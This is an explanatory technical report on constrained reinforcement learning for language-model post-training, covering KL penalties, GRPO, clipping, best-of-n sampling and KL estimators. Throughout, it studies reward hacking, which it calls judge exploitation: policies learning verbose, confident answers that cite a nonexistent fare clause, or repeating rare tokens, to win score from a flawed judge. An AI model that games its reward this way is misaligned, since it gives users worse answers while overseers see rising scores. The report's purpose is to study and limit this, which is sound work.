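# Constrained reinforcement learning for language-model post-training: KL penalties, critique-guided optimisation and the exploitation of judges

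## What is being constrained, and why?

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. Developers then turn it into a usable assistant through several shorter stages, together called post-training. In one of these stages, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a scoring process grades them, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score only approximates what the developers want, so many recipes also restrict the training, most commonly by keeping the model close to what it was before reinforcement learning. "Constrained reinforcement learning" covers this restriction and several others.

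### The training loop

In each round the training program draws a batch of prompts, the model generates one or more responses to each, and the scorer attaches a number to every response. The optimiser then changes the weights, and the next round begins with the changed model. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out how far this is from classic reinforcement learning, where an agent takes many actions in an environment that changes as it acts. Here a whole response counts as one action, the score normally comes once, for the finished text, and the response has no influence on which prompt comes next. (Training on multi-step tool use is closer to the classic picture.)

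Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*, $\pi_\theta$, because it is a rule for acting. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible response. Training also uses two frozen copies of the model. The *reference model*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is usually the checkpoint from which reinforcement learning started, and is used to measure how far the policy has moved. The *old policy*, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, is the copy that generated the current batch of responses, and is replaced with every batch. At the first update, all three are the same network. After a thousand batches, the old policy is still nearly identical to the policy, but the reference model may differ substantially from both. The reference model can also be updated during training. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper in which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced the algorithm described below, includes an iterative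 version that resets the reference model to the current policy at the start of each outer round.

The score can come from a trained reward model, a rule-based check or a language-model judge. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) identifies a different weakness in each.

A reward model is a network trained on human choices between pairs of responses to give any new response a single score. That score compresses many context-dependent preferences, and it readily retains features that often accompanied human approval, such as formatting or an authoritative tone. A rule-based check runs unit tests on a program or compares a mathematical answer with the known one. It is much harder to fool within its scope, but that scope is narrow, so a correct final answer passes even if the reasoning is invented. A judge is a language model that reads and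 grades the response. It can grade almost anything and costs little compared with human annotators, but its blind spots and linguistic biases become part of the reward.

The sources also mix in practice. *DeepSeekMath* trained a reward model on labels from a rule that checked whether the answer was correct.

### Why an imperfect score invites overoptimisation

Suppose a user asks whether a train ticket is refundable, and the policy produces two responses. One is a single accurate sentence, and the other is four confident paragraphs that cite a nonexistent clause of the fare conditions. A judge with a mild preference for long, confident answers gives the short one 7 out of 10 and the long one 8. The optimiser has access only to these scores, not to the fare conditions, so it makes the longer style more likely. The next batch contains more responses of that kind, some longer still, and the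 judge scores the longest of those highest. After a few hundred rounds, the average score has risen even though the answers have got worse.

At the start of such a run, the answers may improve. If the original model was too terse, some extra length helps the user, so the judge's preference for longer answers is useful for a while. In a typical failure, quality therefore rises and then falls, and someone who watches only the judge's score cannot tell when the decline began. Lambert gives verbose, confident-sounding text as a standard case, along with an odder one in which policies repeat rare tokens because some artefact of the reward model's training gives those tokens a high score.

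Detecting the turn requires a second measurement. The *proxy reward* is the score used in training, and the *gold reward* is a more trusted score used only to check it. Human ratings would be the natural choice for gold, but they are expensive, and tracing a curve over a whole run takes a great many of them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model instead. Their 6-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy models on those labels, so they could measure both scores at any point in training. The gold model is as fallible a judge of real quality as any other reward model, but the experiment defines its score as the true one, which is enough to measure the gap between proxy and gold.

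*Overoptimisation* is further training that raises the proxy reward while the gold reward stalls or falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, only for the regime in which a higher proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward. The wider definition seems more useful for someone running an experiment, because once the gold reward plateaus, extra proxy reward is already useless. This report uses *judge exploitation* for overoptimisation against a language-model judge, where the policy gains score from the judge's errors rather than from better responses. The term does not imply intent, and in the ticket example no part of the system represents the idea of fooling anyone.

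Overoptimisation is also different from overfitting, though the curves look alike. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, by the same measure. An overoptimised policy has learned the wrong objective, and may generalise well enough to earn high proxy reward on new prompts.

The usual explanation for the late decline is that the scorer makes more errors on unfamiliar text. A reward model learns from responses written by an earlier model, so its scores are most reliable for similar text. Wang and colleagues describe strong optimisation as pushing the policy towards outputs that were scarce in the scorer's training data, where surface features can dominate the score. If that is right, a policy that stays near its starting point stays where the score can be trusted, which is the main argument for limiting its distance from that point.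 However, this argument doesn't address errors that the scorer already makes near the starting point. A judge that overrates length, for example, misjudges the starting model's own responses because they vary in length, and the policy can exploit that error without producing unfamiliar text.

### GRPO, step by step

Some of the limits are built into the update rule. For several years the standard choice was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for simulated robots and video games. PPO needs an estimate of how much better or worse a response was than expected for its prompt. The expectation comes from a second network, the value model, which for language models is typically about as large as the policy. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) removes this network and instead samples several responses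 to the same prompt, using their average score as the expectation.

For a prompt $q$ the old policy generates a group of $G$ responses $o_1,\dots,o_G$; *DeepSeekMath* used 64. The scorer gives them rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$. Each response then receives an *advantage*, its reward minus the group's mean, which in the original version GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

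For example, if one of four solutions to a mathematics problem is correct, the group's rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. Subtracting the mean gives the correct solution an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, so the advantages sum to zero. Dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.43, changes these values to 1.73 and −0.58. (Code that uses the sample standard deviation, with $G-1$ in the denominator, gives 1.5 and −0.5.) Every token in a response gets that response's advantage, so the update raises the probability of every token in the correct solution, including any pointless ones, and lowers the probability of every token in the wrong solutions, including any correct first lines. With enough groups, these errors in assigning credit should roughly cancel.

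If all four rewards are equal, all four advantages are zero and the group provides no learning signal. Subtracting the mean also makes it harmless for a judge to score every response too high by the same amount, but scoring long responses too high still does harm, because length varies within the group and the error remains after the subtraction.

Dividing by the standard deviation is optional and disputed. It raises a correct response's advantage from 0.98 to 7.9 when that response is the only correct one in a group of 64, but only from 0.5 to 1 when half the group is correct. Liu and colleagues regard the extra weight on very easy and very hard prompts as a bias, and their variant, Dr. GRPO, removes the division. Lambert notes that this also reduces the weight of a lone success on a hard problem, which may be the example most worth learning from.

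Normalising advantages calls for further caution when a judge assigns the scores. Scores of 0.81, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.80 give the same normalised advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0. A difference of 0.01, which could easily come from the judge's formatting preferences, therefore affects training as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

Then comes the update. For each token GRPO computes the *probability ratio* $\rho$, the token's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the old policy. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a ratio above 1 means that the update has made the sampled token more likely, and a ratio below 1 less likely. Each token then contributes

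$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \bar\rho A_i\big)-\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\bar\rho$ is the clipped ratio: it equals $\rho$ as long as $\rho$ lies between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, and stops at the nearer of these two limits otherwise. The optimiser maximises the average of this quantity, taken first over the tokens of a response, then over the group, then over prompts. The part with "min" comes from PPO. The part with $\beta$ is the KL penalty.

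Suppose the clipping parameter $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, the value that worked best for Schulman and colleagues, and a token in the response with advantage 0.75 had probability 0.10 under the old policy. As the update raises that probability to 0.12, the ratio rises to 1.2 and the token's contribution to the objective grows from 0.75 to 0.90. Beyond this point the contribution stays flat, so the token's gradient is zero. For a token in one of the wrong responses, the contribution becomes flat once the ratio falls below 0.8. If the ratio has moved the wrong way, for example because a token from the good response has become less likely, the "min" selects the unclipped term and the full corrective gradient remains.

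The reason for clipping is that the optimiser often takes several gradient steps on one batch, and the responses in the batch say less and less about the policy as it departs from the copy that wrote them. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with no limit on the step at all. (One task accounts for the negative figure.)

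### KL divergence

The penalty in the formula above needs a measure of the distance between two probability distributions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from $P$ to $Q$ is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The KL divergence of $P$ from $Q$ is the average, over many outcomes drawn from $P$, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each outcome is under $P$ than under $Q$. Here $P$ is the policy, $Q$ is the reference model, and the outcomes are whole responses. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

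Suppose that only the opening of a response matters and there are two possibilities: it begins with "Certainly!" or it does not. The reference model uses the word half of the time and the policy 90% of the time. The divergence is

$$0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.5}\approx 0.53-0.16=0.37\ \text{nats}.$$

With the two models exchanged, the divergence is 0.51, so it is not a distance in the strict sense, although many researchers call it one. In the original direction, adopting a new habit raises the divergence much more than abandoning an old one. A policy that never uses an opening the reference model used half of the time has a divergence of 0.69 nats. A policy that uses, half of the time, an opening the reference model used once in a hundred responses has a divergence of 1.61 nats.

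A *KL penalty* subtracts the divergence, multiplied by a weight $\beta$, from the reward, so a large enough gain in reward can still justify a large divergence. A *KL budget* caps the divergence at a fixed level, regardless of the reward.

### Step size, total drift and content

Clipping and the KL penalty in GRPO both keep the policy near another model. Clipping limits each update relative to the old policy, which is replaced after every batch, so small changes can accumulate. The token with probability 0.10 could rise to 0.12 in one batch, 0.144 in the next and 0.62 after ten, without crossing the clipping threshold. Only the KL penalty limits this cumulative drift, because it compares the policy with a reference model that stays fixed across these batches.

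Clipping does not firmly limit even a single update. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that it removes the incentive to move a probability further but leaves the ratio and the KL divergence unbounded. All tokens share the same weights, so gradients from other tokens can push a clipped token's ratio well past the threshold. Clipping also has no effect in many language-model runs, because they take only one gradient step per batch. On the first step after sampling, the policy and the old policy are identical, so every ratio is exactly 1. *DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO, reports a single update per batch, so clipping never acted in its run and the KL penalty, with $\beta$ at 0.04, was the only one of the two limits in force. Lambert describes one step per batch as common practice, with exceptions such as DAPO, a GRPO variant whose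 developers took 16. If a recipe takes one step per batch and also sets $\beta$ to zero, only the learning rate and the length of the run limit how far the policy moves.

The term "KL penalty" can refer to a penalty on divergence from the initial model or, as in the PPO paper, from the *old* policy. The PPO paper tests the latter as a substitute for clipping. The two limits also interact. Gao and colleagues observe that PPO's limit on each step makes divergence from the initial model grow much more slowly, though it does not cap that divergence.

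Unlike a KL penalty, a constraint on behaviour does not compare the model with a reference model. The developer picks a property of the responses, builds a second scorer to measure it, and requires the average score to stay under a cap while the reward rises. For instance, the developer might maximise helpfulness while requiring that no more than 1% of responses be harmful. The model can then drift any distance from the reference model as long as the average stays under the cap.

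A KL limit, by contrast, doesn't depend on what the responses contain, so a small divergence can hide a large change in what matters. If harmful responses go from 1% to 5% of the total and nothing else changes, the divergence is 0.04 nats, about a ninth of what the policy incurred above for using "Certainly!" more often. A cap on harmfulness would catch the rise in harmful responses and ignore the rise in "Certainly!". But it would rely on another score, usually from another reward model or judge, and the policy can exploit the errors in that score too.

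## How does a KL penalty change what the model learns?

A KL penalty and a reward function together determine one best policy, and a few lines of algebra give its formula. Real training only approaches this policy, but the formula helps in judging the penalty because it shows what a perfect optimiser would do with an imperfect score.

### The best policy under a penalty

Take a single prompt and write $r(y)$ for the reward of response $y$. The expected reward minus the KL penalty is

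$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Both sums run over the same responses with the same weights, so they merge into one. Because $r(y)=\beta\log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the reward can then move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

This is nearly a KL divergence, except that the denominators don't add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum $Z$ gives a proper probability distribution:

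$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Now replace the denominator in $J$ by $Z\pi^*(y)$. The probabilities $\pi(y)$ add up to 1, so $\log Z$ comes out of the sum as a constant:

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The policy appears only in the last term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. Lambert calls $\pi^*$ the "reward-tilted reference" in *Lecture 10* of his post-training course. The last line also shows that a policy's objective falls short of the maximum by exactly $\beta$ times its divergence from $\pi^*$. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the same identity for tasks with many steps.

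Suppose there are three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and the scorer gives them rewards 0.5, 0.6 and 1.0. At $\beta=0.1$ the factors $e^{r/\beta}$ are about 148, 403 and 22,026. Multiplying these by the reference probabilities gives 103.9, 117.0 and 220.3. Dividing each by their sum, 441.1, gives the third row below.

| $\beta$ | A | B | C | Average reward | KL divergence (nats) |
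|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.700 | 0.290 | 0.010 | 0.534 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.675 | 0.309 | 0.016 | 0.539 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 0.236 | 0.265 | 0.499 | 0.776 | 1.67 |
| 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.987 | 0.995 | 4.48 |

Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* that, at the optimum, the reward minus $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the same for every response, which makes such tables easy to check. At $\beta=0.1$ it is 0.609 for all three. C has the highest reward, but its rise from 1% to 50% incurs a penalty of 0.391, which brings it level with the others.

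The penalty reweights what the reference model already does. It multiplies each probability by a positive factor and renormalises, so every response that had a positive probability keeps one. At $\beta=0.1$, C rises from 1% of the output to half, even if its reward is high only because the judge overrates it. A has the lowest reward but still makes up 24%, so the penalty doesn't remove bad responses either. Only a response with a reference probability of exactly zero stays at zero, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, and a language model's output layer gives practically every string of tokens some probability.

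Adding the same amount to every score changes nothing, as with GRPO's advantages, because the extra factor cancels. The scale of the scores matters, because $r$ enters only as $r/\beta$. A judge that marks out of 10 needs a $\beta$ ten times as large as one that marks out of 1, so a published value of $\beta$ means little without the scale of the reward. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), the OpenAI paper that brought this objective to pretrained language models, normalised its reward model's scores to mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference model's text.

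As $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimum concentrates on the single highest-scoring response. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and stress that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. With right-or-wrong rewards, many responses tie for the maximum, and at $\beta=0$ a varied mix of correct solutions scores the same as one solution repeated forever. With a tiny positive $\beta$, the optimum keeps the correct solutions in the same proportions as the reference model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the related point that at $\beta=0$ the objective no longer includes the starting model, so it does not discourage forgetting.

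Ziegler and colleagues tested how close training comes to the optimum on a task where they knew the reward exactly. A 124-million-parameter model continued passages from books, and a classifier trained on Amazon reviews scored how positive the result was. The researchers estimated the optimum by drawing many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them by $e^{r/\beta}$. After 2 million training continuations, the trained policies still had clearly lower reward than the optimum at the same KL divergence, but longer training closed most of the gap. They could make this comparison only at small divergences, because at large ones the reference model almost never writes the responses the optimal policy favours.

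### A price or a cap

Write $\Delta$ for the limit in a KL budget. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, find the best policy within it by means of a Lagrange multiplier, the standard tool for maximising under a constraint. The multiplier turns the limit into a charge for exceeding it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\big(D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\Delta\big).$$

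The term $\beta\Delta$ doesn't depend on the policy, so for a given $\beta$ the best policy is the same $\pi^*$ as before. We then choose the $\beta$ at which the divergence of $\pi^*$ equals $\Delta$. In the example, a budget of 1.67 nats gives the same policy as $\beta=0.1$. The multiplier $\beta$ is also the rate at which reward rises with the budget. At $\beta=0.1$, raising the budget by 0.01 nats adds about 0.001 to the reward. Raising the budget beyond 4.61 nats adds nothing, because the policy already produces C every time.

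A fixed $\beta$ and a fixed cap on the KL divergence behave differently when the rewards change. Suppose the scorer raises C's reward from 1.0 to 2.0. If $\beta$ stays at 0.1, C goes from half of the output to more than 99.99%, and the divergence rises to 4.6 nats. If the cap stays at 1.67 nats instead, C ends up at about 51%, and the matching $\beta$ rises to about 0.32. A cap therefore protects better against a scorer that suddenly overrates something. The drawback is that the optimum uses all the divergence allowed as long as any more reward is available, so under a generous cap, training will use the last nats even if they only exploit the scorer's errors.

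Yang and colleagues limit the divergence from the reference model on each prompt separately, which requires a different $\beta$ for each. Training runs normally use one $\beta$ for all prompts, which corresponds to a limit on the *average* divergence. The policy can then stay close to the reference model on most prompts and move very far from it on the few where it can gain the most in score.

### Adjusting β to hit a target

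Nobody knows in advance which $\beta$ will produce a given divergence. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds could end at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target and let a feedback rule adjust $\beta$ during training:

$$e_t=\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{\text{KL}_t-\text{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right),\qquad \beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t).$$

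Here $\text{KL}_t$ is the current divergence, estimated from samples, and "clip" limits the relative error to between −0.2 and 0.2. Suppose the target is 6 nats, the current divergence is 9 nats and $\beta$ is 0.10. The relative error is 0.5, clipping reduces it to 0.2, and $\beta$ becomes $0.10\times1.02=0.102$. If the divergence were 5.4 nats instead, the error would be −0.1 and $\beta$ would fall to 0.099.

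No update changes $\beta$ by more than 2%, so doubling it takes at least 35 updates. That was slow but workable for the paper's style tasks, which allowed about 2,000 updates (2 million continuations in batches of 1,024). The KL targets were 6 nats for vividly descriptive text and 10 nats for cheerful text. For summarisation, the same researchers kept $\beta$ fixed at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

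The rule resembles the usual numerical method for solving the Lagrangian. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026), which is not about language models, derives a similar update, in which the multiplier rises when the divergence exceeds the budget and falls when it is below. Neither rule enforces a hard limit, because each adjusts the penalty only after the divergence has changed. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports a PPO run in which adaptive control failed. With $\beta$ starting at 0.05, the policy drifted so far that the penalty came to dominate the reward, and the reward began to fall midway through training.

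Control engineers deal with overshoot by reacting to the accumulated error and the error's rate of change as well as the current error. *Pixelis* (2026) does this to hold the divergence per token between 0.10 and 0.20, and reports faster settling and less overshoot than with a purely proportional rule. According to Lambert, most developers instead returned to a small fixed $\beta$ or dropped the penalty, and TRL, a widely used training library, no longer includes the adaptive controller.

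### The optimum as a Bayesian update

The formula for $\pi^*$ has the same form as Bayes' rule, in which a posterior probability is proportional to a prior probability times the likelihood of the evidence. Korbak and colleagues argue that $\pi^*$ is in fact a posterior. The prior is the reference model, the evidence is the assumption that the response is optimal, and the likelihood of that evidence given response $y$ is $e^{r(y)/\beta}$. This likelihood is a valid probability only if the reward is never positive, which one can always arrange by subtracting a constant from the reward.

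In the example, subtracting 1 from each reward gives −0.5, −0.4 and 0. At $\beta=0.1$ the likelihoods are 0.0067, 0.018 and 1, so the score is evidence of 148 to 1 in favour of C over A. The prior odds were 70 to 1 against C, so the posterior odds are about 2.1 to 1 in its favour, as the table shows. $\beta$ sets how strongly the score counts as evidence. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a very weak penalty amounts to taking the score as absolute truth, while a strong one gives a modest update.

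On this reading, the penalty does more than prevent damage, because it supplies the prior that training updates. The reading also separates two ways training can fail. The target distribution may be wrong because the reward doesn't capture what people want, or training may not reach the target. Judge exploitation is the first kind of failure, so a better optimiser makes it worse.

But this interpretation doesn't make the judge's scores more reliable as evidence. Treating a half-point difference in score as odds of 148 to 1 would be reasonable only if the judge were almost never wrong about such differences. Developers choose $\beta$ by trial and error, not by measuring how often the judge errs. Korbak and colleagues concede that their perspective offers little guidance on settings like this one. It also doesn't explain why reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence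 in earlier experiments.

They also suggest that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They argue that reward maximisation without a KL term degenerates, while methods that minimise a divergence without being reinforcement learning work well, so the divergence must account for the success. The claim that reward maximisation degenerates without a KL term now looks too strong as a description of practice. Lambert shows a GRPO run on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with $\beta=0$ in which the reward climbs over about a million responses while the divergence rises and then fluctuates. Unpenalised training would collapse if it ran to its optimum, but a finite run with a rule-based reward can stop long before that.

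The Bayesian view is also useful in practice, because a developer can sample from a posterior without changing the model's weights. One way is to reject unacceptable responses and draw again. This actually forbids those responses, because rejecting them amounts to giving them a reward of minus infinity. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the same Bayesian view to imitate reinforcement learning for agents whose weights the developer cannot change.

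### The two directions of KL

This penalty uses *reverse* KL, which averages over the policy's own responses. *Forward* KL, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, averages over the reference model's responses and is large when the policy almost never gives responses that the reference model often gives.

A forward penalty leads to a different optimum, which *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives:

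$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda-r(y)},$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant above the highest reward that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the three responses at $\beta=0.1$ this gives 0.140, 0.072 and 0.788. C reaches 79%, compared with 50% under the reverse penalty, because C makes up only 1% of the responses over which forward KL averages and its growth hardly registers. At $\beta=0.05$ the order is the other way round, with C at 89% under the forward penalty and 99% under the reverse one. A forward penalty shrinks A and B only in rough proportion to $\beta$, while under a reverse penalty they shrink exponentially. So forward KL is better at keeping old behaviour alive, and reverse KL, at moderate strength, is better at holding back behaviour that used to be rare. For judge exploitation the second property is usually the more relevant one.

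The direction of the KL divergence also affects how the policy approaches its target. The last line of the derivation shows that penalised reinforcement learning minimises the reverse KL divergence from the policy to $\pi^*$. If the policy could match $\pi^*$ exactly, minimising either direction would give the same policy. If it can't, reverse KL tends to favour a policy that concentrates on some of the likely responses and neglects others (*mode-seeking*), while forward KL tends to favour one that covers them all (*mode-covering*). Minimising forward KL to $\pi^*$ requires samples from $\pi^*$, and *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) describes drawing these as intractable. Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem because its target is a dataset, which already provides samples.

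Lambert argues that language models often forget less under the mode-seeking direction than under the mode-covering one, although one might expect the opposite. A model has many modes, and reinforcement learning can shift one of them towards high reward without changing the rest. Supervised fine-tuning has to spread the model's probability over the new data, which can take probability away from older knowledge.

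Experiments have produced different results on whether forward or reverse KL works better. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that reverse KL to the reference model worked better for training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, probably because forward KL kept the output more random than was useful. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found forward KL significantly better. The researchers attribute this to their comparison distribution, a heuristic variant of the current policy that the model should not imitate closely. The two results are compatible if the better direction depends on how good the anchor model is.

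### Best-of-n sampling

A developer can also use a KL budget without any training. *Best-of-n sampling* draws $n$ responses from the reference model, scores them and returns the highest-scoring one. The distribution of returned responses moves further from the reference model's as $n$ grows.

The usual expression for its KL divergence comes from a short calculation. Rank all possible responses by reward, and let $u$ be the share of the reference model's output that scores no higher than a given response. If no single response is likely, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for an ordinary sample, and the highest of $n$ samples has density $nu^{n-1}$. The divergence is the average of $\log(nu^{n-1})$ under that density. The average of $\log u$ is $-1/n$, so the result is

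$$\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This gives 0.64 nats for $n=4$, 1.84 for $n=16$ and 3.17 for $n=64$. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the expression is an upper bound, although many papers had treated it as exact. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As *n* grows, best-of-*n* soon returns the better one almost every time, but the divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the expression grows without limit.

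The bound is tight when the same response is unlikely to appear twice among the $n$ samples. If no response has a probability above $\delta$, the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, which is below 0.0005 nats for 16 samples and a $\delta$ of one in a million. The expression is therefore accurate for essays at moderate $n$, but it can be much too high for multiple-choice answers. A graph that uses it for such answers overstates the KL divergence of best-of-*n*.

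Best-of-*n* uses only the order of the scores, whereas $\pi^*$ also depends on their size. In the three-response example, best-of-*n* needs 69 samples to raise C's probability to 50%. By then A has almost disappeared, although B scores only 0.1 more. The average reward is 0.80 at an actual divergence of 2.23 nats (the expression gives 3.25). At the same divergence, $\pi^*$ has an average reward of about 0.83. Best-of-*n* does worse because some of its divergence comes from favouring B over A, which adds little reward.

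The gap between best-of-*n* and the KL-constrained optimum can become negligible for long responses. Yang and colleagues prove that the divergence between the two distributions, divided by the number of tokens, goes to zero if the model generates each token independently of the others, the reward is a sum of rewards for single tokens, and $n$ grows exponentially with the length of the response. Real language models violate the first assumption because each token depends on all the previous ones. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, relax it to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of previous ones, with a reward that adds up over neighbouring steps. They also show that, for a single output rather than a long sequence, the two methods agree exactly only if the distance of the reward below its maximum is exponentially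 distributed, and there is no particular reason to expect that of a judge's scores.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) presents a variant that takes the size of the scores into account. It draws $n$ responses and picks one at random with probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. As $n$ grows, the distribution of the chosen response approaches $\pi^*$, and the divergence between the two shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) shows that this distribution always stays closer to the reference model than $\pi^*$ does, including when $n$ is small.

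Neither version can reach a large KL divergence in practice, because the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the divergence. Best-of-*n* would need at least 60,000 responses per prompt to reach the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed when training a model to write cheerful text.

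## How is the constraint built into a training run, and why do some recipes leave it out?

The formula for the best policy assumes the KL divergence is known, but a training run can't compute it exactly. The divergence is a sum over all possible responses, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{5000}$ possible responses of 1,000 tokens. The training program has to estimate the divergence from the few responses the policy has just generated, and then turn that estimate into a gradient. Many programs estimate the divergence correctly but compute the wrong gradient, so they apply a different penalty from the one in their stated objective.

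### Estimating the divergence from sampled tokens

The program runs each sampled response through the frozen reference model as well, which gives a second probability for every token. Let $w$ be the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, compare three estimators that practitioners took from an informal note by John Schulman, the first author of the PPO paper. Their usual names are $k_1$, $k_2$ and $k_3$:

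$$k_1=-\log w,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\log w)^2,\qquad k_3=w-1-\log w.$$

KL divergence is defined as the average of $k_1$, so the mean of $k_1$ over many samples is correct. But a single value can be far off, and *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* notes that the estimate can be negative, which a true divergence never is. $k_2$ is never negative, but its mean is slightly wrong. $k_3$ adds $w-1$ to $k_1$ to cancel some of the noise. This doesn't change the mean, because the reference model's probabilities add up to 1 and so $w$ averages exactly 1 over the policy's own samples.

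In the earlier example, the reference model opens with "Certainly!" half of the time and the policy does so 90% of the time. If each opening is one token, $w$ is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, for "Certainly!" and 0.5/0.1, or 5, for the alternative.

| Estimator | "Certainly!" sampled | Other opening sampled | Average over the policy's samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.368 |
| $k_2$ | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.285 |
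| $k_3$ | 0.143 | 2.391 | 0.368 |

The true divergence is 0.368 nats, so $k_1$ and $k_3$ are right on average and $k_2$ is too low. Here $k_3$ is no less noisy than $k_1$, with a standard deviation of 0.67 against 0.66. If the policy used "Certainly!" only 60% of the time, the standard deviations would be 0.005 for $k_3$ and 0.20 for $k_1$. The advantage of $k_3$ therefore depends on the two models being close. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) make this point more generally in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, and add that the variance of $k_3$ can be infinite when the reference model often produces text that the policy almost never does.

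### In the reward or in the loss

One way to use the estimate is to subtract $\beta$ times its value from the reward, without differentiating through it. The optimiser then handles the penalty the same way it handles the score. PPO for language models traditionally does this with $k_1$. GRPO instead puts $k_3$ into the loss, the quantity that the optimiser minimises, and differentiates through the estimate.

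These give different gradients because a change in the weights affects the average of an estimator $k$ in two ways. It changes the value of $k$ for each response, and it changes how often the policy writes each response:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[k]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\nabla k]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[k\,\nabla\log\pi].$$

The correct gradient of the KL penalty is the sum of two terms. The first is the change in the KL estimate with the sampled tokens held fixed, and the second comes from the change in the probability of sampling those tokens. Automatic differentiation treats the sampled tokens as fixed, so putting the penalty in the loss gives only the first term, while putting it in the reward gives only the second. Whether one term is enough depends on the KL estimator.

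For $k_1$ in the loss, the reference model's probability doesn't depend on the weights being trained, so it drops out on differentiation and leaves $\nabla\log\pi$. The average of this over fresh samples, meaning samples from the current policy, is

$$\sum_y\pi(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)=\nabla\sum_y\pi(y)=\nabla 1=0.$$

The penalty therefore adds noise but no pull towards the reference model. The second term must then be the whole gradient for $k_1$, so using $k_1$ in the reward is correct.

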